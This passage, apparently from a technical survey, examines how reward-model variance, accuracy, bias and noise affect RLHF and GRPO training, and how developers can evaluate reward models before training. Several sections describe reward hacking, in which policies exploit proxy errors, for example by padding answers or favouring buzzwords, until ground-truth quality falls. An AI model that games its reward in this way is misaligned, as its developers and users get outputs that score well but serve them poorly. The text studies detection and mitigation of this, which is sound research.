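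In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, after 300 iterations GRPO was ahead of training without the division by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and about 7 on harder ones. The gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was within the variation between runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect in a short test with a 1-billion-parameter model. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, while the two runs without the division, which also changed how the algorithm treats answer length, reached 52.9% and 54.4%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also reports little effect on mathematics.

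These results are compatible with the harm found for learned reward models. When a program checks the answers reliably, a single success among many failures is a real difference and warrants a large update, whereas a single high score from a learned reward model may be an error.

### Choosing prompts by their variance

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and no division can change that. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. In groups of eight, the probability is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at 5% and 92% at 1%. So variance still determines how often a prompt contributes anything.

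DAPO, an algorithm from 2025, discards groups with equal rewards. Several methods from 2026 go further and favour prompts with high variance:

- *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) first samples a few outputs per prompt to estimate the success rate. It then spends the remaining samples on prompts whose success rate falls within a chosen range.
- *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) treats variance as a continuous score and gives more samples to prompts with intermediate success rates.
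- *Goldilocks RL* trains a second model to predict how much the rewards for a question will vary.
- Ge and colleagues sample prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards. On the largely solved problems, where the division made no difference, this method was ahead of training without normalisation.

*RAGEN-2* offers direct evidence of why such selection might work. It sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured two parts of the gradient. The part from the task reward grew steadily with variance. The part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs was about the same in every group, so its relative influence was greatest on low-variance prompts. *RAGEN-2* therefore ranks the prompts in each batch by variance and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. With variances of 0.25, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01 and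 a share of 90%, it would keep the first two prompts. The paper reports consistent improvements in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) keeps the groups in which every output is correct and adds artificial outputs with a reward of 0. Adding one to a group of eight correct outputs gives each correct output an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. The paper reports that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance. The added variance contains no information about which correct outputs are better.

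Most of this work uses rewards that a program can check. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the idea to instruction following, with scores based on a list of criteria, and notes that earlier methods assume right-or-wrong rewards. All these methods compare prompts under one reward, so their success does not show that variance can identify the best of several reward models. With a learned reward model, the methods could also favour prompts whose scores vary widely because the model scores responses incorrectly.

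### Training reward models to widen the gaps

Razin and colleagues suggest that developers could also increase the variance while training the reward model, by encouraging a larger margin between the preferred and the rejected output. They did not test this. One simple version subtracts a fixed margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The reward model then has to score the preferred output higher by an additional $m$ to reach the same loss. How much this widens the gaps depends on how consistent the labels are. If 5% of labellers disagree with the majority about a pair, a margin of 1 increases the best-fitting gap from 2.9 to 3.9 points. If 45% disagree, it increases the gap from 0.20 to 0.37. Normalisation would remove any proportional increase that all the gaps share, but not the change in their relative sizes. In this calculation, the gap grows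 by a larger proportion for the pair with less reliable labels.

A margin also acts only on the pairs in the training data, which may differ from the policy's outputs. There is better evidence for training on the policy's own outputs. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, this raised both the normalised variance and on-policy accuracy without any change to the loss.

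## When a wide spread of scores misleads

Methods that widen the gaps between scores can also widen gaps between responses that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. A reward model that strongly favours long answers may have high reward variance for that reason alone. Splitting the variance into signal and error shows how much of it can improve the policy.

### Signal and error

Put the reward model and the ground truth on a common scale and call the difference between them the error, $e = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - r_{\mathrm{G}}$. Over the policy's outputs for one prompt,

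$$\mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}] = \mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm{G}}] + \mathrm{Var}[e] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\mathrm{G}}, e).$$

An error unrelated to quality has zero covariance with the ground truth, so its variance adds to the total. If the reward model tends to overrate poor outputs and underrate good ones, the covariance is negative, as it is for Model B in the four-output example. Model B's variance of 0.123 is the sum of 0.153 from the ground truth, 0.190 from the error and −0.220 from the covariance term.

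The correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards is a simpler measure. A linear fit to the ground truth accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the reward variance. For model B, $\rho$ is 0.32, so the share is only about 10%.

Two reward models can have the same variance but correlate very differently with output quality. Suppose a policy produces each of four outputs 25% of the time. Model C fails to rank the two middling outputs correctly, while model D scores outputs only by length.

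| Output | Length in words | Ground-truth reward | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 350 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Reward models C and D both have a variance of 0.2, but the correlation with the ground truth is 0.8 for C and 0 for D. For a tabular policy, the proxy reward initially rises at a rate of 0.05 under either model, while the ground-truth reward rises at 0.04 under C and does not rise under D. With long training and no KL penalty, the policy ends up always producing the highest-scoring output. The average ground-truth reward goes from 0 to 0.6 under C and to −0.2 under D.

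A bias can also raise the variance without making the ground-truth reward rise faster. Adding model D's scores to the ground truth doubles the variance to 0.4, so the proxy reward rises twice as fast as it would in training on the ground truth alone. The ground-truth reward still rises at a rate of 0.05. If the developer rescales the biased scores to the original variance of 0.2, that rate falls to 0.035, because the length bias accounts for half of the variance.

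### Speed and direction

Variance and correlation affect different parts of the result. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies each output's initial probability by $e^{r_{\mathrm{RM}}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a strong penalty, this raises the average ground-truth reward by about $\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}, r_{\mathrm{G}})/\lambda$, at a KL divergence of about $\mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}]/(2\lambda^2)$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

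$$\Delta V_{\mathrm{G}} \approx \rho\, \sigma_{\mathrm{G}} \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}$ is the standard deviation of the ground-truth reward. The reward model's own variance has cancelled out. A wider spread moves the policy faster, but the gain at a given distance from the initial policy depends on the correlation. Model C achieves 80% of the gain that the ground truth would at the same small KL divergence, and model D achieves none. This fits the Pythia experiment, in which more accurate reward models tended to need less KL divergence for the same ground-truth reward.

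The formula is exact if the two rewards have a joint normal distribution. Otherwise it holds only for small changes, because the rewards may correlate differently on a trained policy's outputs than on the initial policy's.

### Ground-truth reward against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the policy moves further. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty. The ground-truth reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the formula that fitted the ground-truth curves was

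$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

For best-of-N sampling, the formula was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different constants. The researchers chose both formulas by experiment and note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. The coefficient $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while $\beta$ fell as the models grew, so larger reward models mainly delayed the decline. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, reducing $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak by 62% and nearly quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

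The independent noise that Wen and colleagues assumed in their formula cannot explain the decline, because it only makes the ground-truth reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. A developer who measures signal and error only on the initial policy's outputs can miss this kind of error. The possible late reward hacking in the Pythia runs would be consistent with it.

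### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formula to methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of the ground-truth reward, and the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithmic form is not the only one that fits the data.

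Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They treat the outputs' ground-truth rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that the gain is at most

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. The first term is the gain that the approximation above gives when the correlation is perfect. The second is an upper limit that further optimisation cannot raise, because the comparisons contain only limited information about which outputs are best.

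Aouad and colleagues tested the ceiling by training small reward models on $M$ comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest ground-truth gain from best-of-N sampling. For the smallest reward models, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. They confirmed the pattern by reweighting sampled outputs, but left tests with policy training to future work.

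Later results give less support to another finding of Gao and colleagues, that a KL penalty had the same effect on the ground-truth reward as stopping early in their runs. They had warned that this could depend on the training settings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped all their AlpacaFarm runs early and still found that a KL penalty helped. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the penalty and 44.2% without it.

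### Why low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025) examines how a reward model can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy.

Suppose all ground-truth rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right about every output except one, which the initial policy produces once in 10,000 samples. That output's ground-truth reward is −1, the lowest possible, but the reward model gives it 1.1. The mean squared error is about 0.0004, and ranking accuracy on pairs of the initial policy's outputs is at least 99.98%. But the policy with the highest proxy reward produces that output every time.

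Reaching that policy takes a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. Gao and colleagues used up to best-of-60,000 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 10, and 60,000 samples would include the bad output 99.8% of the time. Making the output ten times rarer cuts the mean squared error tenfold but adds only 2.3 to the KL divergence needed. Therefore, unless the average error is zero, enough optimisation can still lead to a bad policy.

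A tabular policy would be very slow to discover such a rare output, but a language model can learn the underlying habit, such as padding, from milder and more common examples. Liu and colleagues say that the reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that the policy will move into during optimisation, and that these may be nearly absent from the training data.

### Spread from bias and noise in recent work

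The clearest measured case is RM-Gemma-2B, whose wide spread of scores came with large proxy gains but comparatively small ground-truth gains.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how one bad score can dominate a group. A policy gives four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. The wordy answer accounts for about 69% of the group's variance, so a developer who looked only at the spread would mistake one bad score for a strong training signal.

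Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range for each score and to treat the width of that range as noise. They subtract the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate the signal variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{s}}^2$, then multiply each output's advantage by

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{s}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{s}}^2 + \sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance for that output. On the half of the UltraFeedback test outputs with the narrowest ranges, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in the ground-truth scores, compared with 56% for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the main experiments test only these predictions, not policies trained with the weights. The method also cannot remove a bias that the reward model holds with confidence. If it is sure that long answers are better, the length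 bias counts as signal.

Errors can also narrow the spread of scores. Random mistakes in the preference labels make the best-fitting score gaps smaller, so correcting them can increase both accuracy and variance. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that policies trained with GRPO became safer when the reward model was trained with a method that corrects for noisy labels. On HarmBench, a safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with ordinary training and 0.705 and 0.727 with two existing correction methods. These results show that cleaner labels help, but they do not separate the effect of a wider spread from that of a better ranking.

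### What ensembles do to the spread

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them. Suppose each model's scores have a variance of 0.6, made up of 0.2 from the ground truth, 0.1 from a bias that all the models share and 0.3 from the model's own errors, all uncorrelated. A third of that variance comes from the ground truth. The average of four models has a variance of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3/4 = 0.375, of which 53% comes from the ground truth. Averaging cuts the variance by more than a third, entirely by reducing the models' own errors. It does not reduce the shared bias, however many models are averaged.

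Theory and experiments support both parts of this calculation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a proxy reward carry over to the ground truth if the two rewards are close enough on the initial policy's outputs, and uses this result to explain why averaging helps. Any such guarantee must weaken as the policy moves further from its starting point, as the rare-output example implies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ensembles performed better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some failures.

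Other ways of combining an ensemble's scores can remove useful spread. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists two alternatives to the mean, which are taking the lowest score from any member and adjusting the objective for the members' uncertainty. Suppose the second method subtracts the variance between members from their average score. If an original, excellent answer has an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.6, and a routine answer has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, both end up with 0.4, so the reward no longer favors the better answer. No published experiment appears to measure how often this happens, or how much of the spread that ensembles remove was useful.

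### What reward shaping does to the spread

Reward shaping transforms the scores before the policy trains on them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each output's score with that of a reference answer:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma(r_{\mathrm{RM}} - r_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If one output matches the reference score and another scores one point higher, the gap between them becomes 0.23. If the two outputs score five and six points above the reference, the gap shrinks to 0.004. PAR therefore compresses gaps more as scores rise further above the reference, whether or not the gaps reflect quality. In the example of the four tips, a reference score of 5 would turn the scores of 20 and 8 into 1.00 and 0.95, so the wordy answer would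 lose nearly all of its lead but still rank first.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B for one epoch with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers against those of the initial policy. The table shows some of the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward used for training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
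| Unchanged scores | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Average of several reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Standardising the scores did not prevent the collapse, which is unsurprising because it leaves the relative sizes of right and wrong gaps unchanged. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also leaves them unchanged, yet it worked well, probably because it squeezes the scores into a narrower range, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. A stronger relative penalty may also explain part of PAR's success, because the sigmoid shrinks every gap to a quarter of its size or less. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

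One variant provides indirect evidence that shaping can remove useful spread. It used a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, with a slope of about 0.0004 at the reference score, compared with 0.25 for PAR. Most scores are near the reference at the start of training, so the variant almost erased the gaps between them. Win rates were lower early on, as expected from the theory of reward variance. Reward hacking still occurred later, after the scores reached the steep part of the curve.

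PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO, which trains a separate network, the critic, to predict rewards. GRPO has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take the result as support for their view that PAR helps largely by stabilizing the critic's training. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which widens the gaps between rewards that PAR's sigmoid has compressed.

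### Flat regions at the start and at the end

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy causes a large drop in its score. They therefore penalise the squared length of the gradient, a method called gradient regularisation. If $J$ is the average proxy reward and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, the policy's parameters move in the direction

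$$\nabla J - \gamma H \nabla J,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers estimate the second term by computing the gradient again at slightly shifted parameters.

The theory assumes that similar outputs have similar ground-truth rewards, so a reward model that gives two nearly identical outputs very different scores must be wrong about that pair. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces such pairs, so this kind of error affects it less. The proof requires continuous outputs with normally distributed variation, but a language model's outputs are discrete texts, and the theory doesn't define when two texts are similar.

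The experiments are more directly relevant. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty gave the 3-billion-parameter policy a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. The advantage was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters (29.2% versus 27.6%) and 0.5 billion (18.5% versus 16.9%). In another test, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as reward hacking began.

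This is consistent with the finding by Razin and colleagues that a flat landscape harms training, because their result concerns the start of training, when low reward variance leaves the policy stuck on a plateau. Ackermann and colleagues are concerned with the end of training, when the gradient should be small anyway. In their summarisation runs, the gradient was large while the reward rose quickly, and shrank only after the reward had levelled off. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's outputs as the gradient shrank.

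Gradient regularisation should neither fix a low-variance plateau nor make it much worse. The penalty applies throughout training, so it could in principle make a slow start slower, but the second derivatives are also small on the plateau, which makes $\gamma H \nabla J$ much smaller than $\nabla J$ unless $\gamma$ is very large. Regularisation aims to avoid large score differences between similar outputs. It does not require all scores to be close together, and a good reward model can still clearly separate a correct answer from a wrong one.

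A policy can have a tiny gradient at the end of training and still be poor, like the one that stalled on a mediocre output in the earlier five-output example. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat region where the proxy reward is high but wrong, and that monitoring the gradient would then be misleading, though they did not observe this in their experiments. A reward model that consistently gives long answers higher scores could plausibly create such a region, because small changes to a long answer would hardly alter its score.

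## How to design an evaluation that predicts policy improvement

A developer with several candidate reward models can measure much of what affects training before training starts. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tried in separate experiments with steps that rest only on theory. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

### Measurements before training

The prompts should come from the training set, because the reward model scores outputs only for those prompts during training. Drawing 1,000 of them at random takes almost no effort. There is reasonable support for this choice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compared 13 reward models and found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the gains better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2* did for all four policies. For best-of-N sampling, as Razin and colleagues point out, the relevant prompts are the ones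 users will send.

The developer then samples several outputs per prompt from the initial policy, with the settings that training will use. Outputs from another model would not work, because reward variance depends on the policy. With 10 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, every candidate reward model can score the same 10,000 outputs. By comparison, each training run in the test with 13 reward models sampled about 78,000 outputs, and the 39 runs for one policy sampled about 3.1 million. Razin and colleagues tested this step with 10 outputs for each of 500 prompts.

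Next, the developer normalises each reward model's scores over all prompts together, to put them on a common scale. The developer has to use the same prompts for every reward model, because a more varied set would lower the normalised variance.

Razin and colleagues used this scale in most of their experiments, but it may not match what the training algorithm does. A developer who trains on raw scores should also report the scores' typical standard deviation within a prompt, divided by the KL coefficient. This ratio indicates how far the policy can move. GRPO gives the rewards in nearly every group of outputs the same spread, so the average variance matters less and the reliability of the ranking on each prompt matters more. Both adjustments follow from the theory, but nobody appears to have tested them as predictors.

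Labelling is the expensive step. The developer has a judge they trust more than any of the candidates rank or score a random subset of the outputs. The judge can be a person, a program that checks answers or a strong model from a different family than the candidates. Ranking four outputs for each of 200 prompts gives 1,200 pairs. Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, adding outputs per prompt works better than adding prompts. The same labels can be used for all the candidates, but a new policy needs new labels. Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both tested on-policy labels only with another reward model as the judge, so this step is less well tested with people.

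### What to report

The average variance can hide large differences between prompts. The artificial reward model in the Pythia experiment, for example, had almost no variance on half of its prompts. The developer should therefore also report the share of prompts with almost no variance, such as those with a standard deviation below 0.1 on the common scale. This threshold is arbitrary, so it is best to choose it before looking at the results.

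The labels make it possible to calculate on-policy accuracy and the covariance between the reward model's scores $r_i$ and the judge's scores $g_i$. For one prompt with $n$ labelled outputs, the covariance is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)(g_i-\bar g),$$

and the developer averages it over prompts. It is large only if the reward model both separates the outputs and agrees with the judge about which are better. In the four-output example, the two reward models have almost the same correlation with the ground truth (0.33 for A and 0.32 for B), but the covariance is 0.004 for A and 0.043 for B. The covariance correctly identifies B as the faster one at the start. It overstates B's lead, which is 3.6-fold, because it gives rare outputs more weight than training does.

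If the judge only compares outputs, the developer can instead average the gaps between the reward model's scores, counting a gap as positive when the reward model agrees with the judge and negative when it disagrees. For example, if the model agrees with the judge on gaps of 0.8 and 0.5 and disagrees on a gap of 0.1, the average is (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.4.

| Quantity | Needs labels | Evidence as a predictor of RLHF results |
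|---|---|---|
| Average variance | No | Mixed, from one group of researchers |
| Share of prompts with almost no spread | No | Linked to slow learning on those prompts, but untested for comparing reward models |
| On-policy accuracy | Yes | Moderately good for ordinary reward models, in small samples |
| Covariance with the labels | Yes | Untested, though Wen and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sets of scores predicted PPO results about as well as accuracy |

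### Sampling error

An estimate of variance from a few outputs is very imprecise. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true variance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}.$$

With ten outputs the error is 47%, far too large to judge a single prompt. Averaging over $m$ similar prompts divides the error by $\sqrt{m}$, so for 1,000 prompts it is about 1.5%. The last column of the table shows how often an ordinary prompt would look nearly flat by chance, with an estimated variance less than a tenth of the true one.

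| Outputs per prompt | Error for one prompt | Error for the average of 1,000 prompts | Chance of looking nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 82% | 2.6% | 4% |
| 10 | 47% | 1.5% | 0.04% |

Two outputs per prompt can be enough to estimate the average reward variance across prompts, but they give a poor estimate of how many prompts have almost no variance.

Real errors are larger than those in the table. Prompts differ in their true variance, and if the standard deviation of those variances is as large as their mean, the error for 1,000 prompts rises from 1.5% to 3.8%. Rare extreme scores increase the error more. Model A in the four-output example gets most of its variance from the rare output 4. The true variance is 0.001, but about 99% of groups of ten would not contain output 4 and would give an estimate near 0.00006, while the others would give about 0.1. Even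 averaged over 1,000 such prompts, the estimate would have an error of about 30%.

An accuracy of 65% measured on 500 independent pairs has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on different ones. If they disagree on 20% of 500 shared pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for separate sets. Detecting a two-point difference would still take about 2,000 pairs, and the best three of the trained Pythia reward models differed by no more than that. Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than independent ones, which the developer can account for by resampling whole prompts when calculating the confidence interval.

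### Validating the metric

Precise measurements are of little use if the measured quantity does not predict the result of training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the criteria for a good reward model benchmark. Checking this correlation requires many training runs.

The number of reward models limits what such a check can show. To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 with six reward models, 0.56 with 13, 0.45 with 20 and 0.36 with 30. The main Pythia experiment used six, and none of its correlations with the ground-truth gain reached the threshold. If the true correlation were 0.6, a test with 13 reward models would detect it only a little more than half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20.

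Repeated runs with different random seeds reduce noise but do not replace additional reward models. Suppose the variance in gain across runs with the same reward model equals the variance in true gain across reward models. Using one run per reward model would then lower a correlation with the gain by 29%, and averaging three runs per reward model would reduce that loss to 13%.

Several policies are necessary because the best reward model can change with the policy. Ma and colleagues kept one policy fixed in their 2026 protocol so that differences in the results would reflect the reward models. This ranks reward models fairly for that policy, but it cannot show whether the ranking holds for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* has a stronger design because it uses four policies. Its 52 combinations of policy and reward model share the same reward models, so they are not independent observations,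 and the paper rightly reports a separate correlation for each policy.

Researchers should test the metric against results at several training lengths. A metric that predicts the gain after one pass over the prompts may not predict the gain after six, when reward hacking has had time to develop. At each length, they should also record the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, because two policies with the same ground-truth gain may have moved very different distances.

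Rank correlation counts mistakes among the worst reward models, which no developer would choose, as heavily as mistakes among the best. Regret is more relevant in practice because it measures how much gain a developer loses by following the metric. The table uses the RLOO results that Razin and colleagues published for four public reward models to compare the regret of several ways of choosing among them.

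| Reward model chosen by | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, on average | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| RewardBench score | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| Highest variance | 39% | 14% | 19% |
| Highest on-policy accuracy | 2% | 0% or 13% (tie) | 0% |
| Highest average of variance and on-policy accuracy | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing a reward model by variance alone was worse than choosing at random for all three policies, because it always selected the inaccurate RM-Gemma-2B. Choosing by on-policy accuracy worked well, and averaging accuracy with variance helped only by breaking one tie. Four reward models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the right kind of test, because Razin and colleagues had already proposed a similar average for a different group of reward models.

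Designers can overfit a metric, even unintentionally, to the reward models they use to develop it. The final test should therefore use reward models and policies that were not used to design the metric, preferably from other model families, since related models tend to share errors.

### Short pilot runs

Briefly training a policy with each candidate reward model avoids the need for a metric. A short run takes less compute than the full RLHF run that Frick and colleagues call the gold standard, and it still includes the effects of the policy, the algorithm and the scale of the rewards.

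An evaluation can follow the design of *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques. It trained policies with GRPO for 100 steps under four conditions, changing only the reward model and keeping the prompts, initial policy, optimisation settings and number of sampled outputs the same. Evaluators unrelated to the reward models then judged the policies on three benchmarks. This independence matters because a reward model that favours long answers would give high scores to a policy that had learned to write them.

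*EnGRICH* trained its policies on each output's rank in a tournament, so the size of the score gaps did not directly affect training. A developer whose algorithm uses the gaps should keep them in the pilot. *EnGRICH* used the 100 steps to compare reward models, not to forecast the results of longer training.

A short pilot run can lead the developer to choose the wrong reward model. In the earlier five-output example, training on the correct scores was far ahead after five units of time, but training on the altered scores went on to reach a high reward much sooner. Extending one or two pilots to full length would show whether the early order holds. During a pilot, the developer can also remeasure variance, accuracy and KL divergence on the policy's new outputs, which could reveal a collapse in variance or the start of reward hacking.

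A reasonable compromise is to use the measurements to reject weak candidates and run pilots with the two or three that remain. Nobody appears to have tested this combination either, but it is easy to limit the resources it uses.

### Tests for over-optimisation

A different approach is to measure how a reward model behaves under strong selection. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for mathematics, where a program can check whether the selected answer is correct. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and used best-of-N sampling with increasing $N$. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence, $f(x)$ the fitted curve of true reward when an ideal judge selects the answer, and $g(x)$ the curve when the reward model selects it. Their degree of over-optimisation is

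$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ marks the strongest selection. A value of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the ideal judge. If its curve lies below the ideal one throughout, a value of 0.4 means that it loses 40% of the area.

For 14 reward models, $\gamma$ was closely related to the results of best-of-64 sampling and explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring $\gamma$ requires each reward model to score more than 500,000 answers, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a test that would predict it with less computation. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ some of these designs explained for each of two policies.

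| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a base version of GPT-4 | Accuracy | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Accuracy | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | Accuracy | 94% | 80% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Accuracy | 94% | 84% |
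| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Average over all pairs | 89% | 71% |

The design in the first row, used in the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, was almost useless. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well or badly because of length alone. Using several answers from different models helped most. Accuracy in this design required every correct answer to score above every incorrect one, whereas averaging over all pairs gave partial credit.

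Strict accuracy predicted $\gamma$ better than averaging over pairs did, but it was worse at predicting PPO results. Kim and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, and warn against designing a benchmark solely to match $\gamma$. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. One design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another that predicted $\gamma$ almost perfectly explained 74%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.86, a difference too small to establish reliably with 14 reward models. They also tested their preferred design on programming and safety with nine reward models, where it did better than two existing benchmarks, but only for best-of-16 sampling.

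A more basic limitation for policy-gradient training is that $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, because best-of-N sampling uses only their order. The artificial Pythia reward model would get a perfect $\gamma$ of 0, although it trained the policy more slowly than four less accurate models. The test is useful for finding errors among high-scoring outputs, but a developer would still have to measure reward variance separately.

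An evaluation can use both the policy's own outputs and answers from many models, because they serve different purposes. Accuracy on the policy's outputs shows how training will begin, while accuracy on better outputs from other models indicates whether the reward model can still rank correctly once the policy has improved. Adding a few of these better outputs to the labelled subset would take little extra work, as long as the developer reports the two accuracies separately.

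### Distances between reward functions

Before RLHF became common for language models, researchers had already looked for ways to compare two reward functions without training a policy. The work grew out of reward shaping, where a paper from 1999 identified changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a distance that ignores such changes. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is better, then turns the correlation $\rho$ between the remaining rewards into the distance

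$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1. STARC, published in 2024, is a more general family of distances that also standardises the rewards before comparing them.

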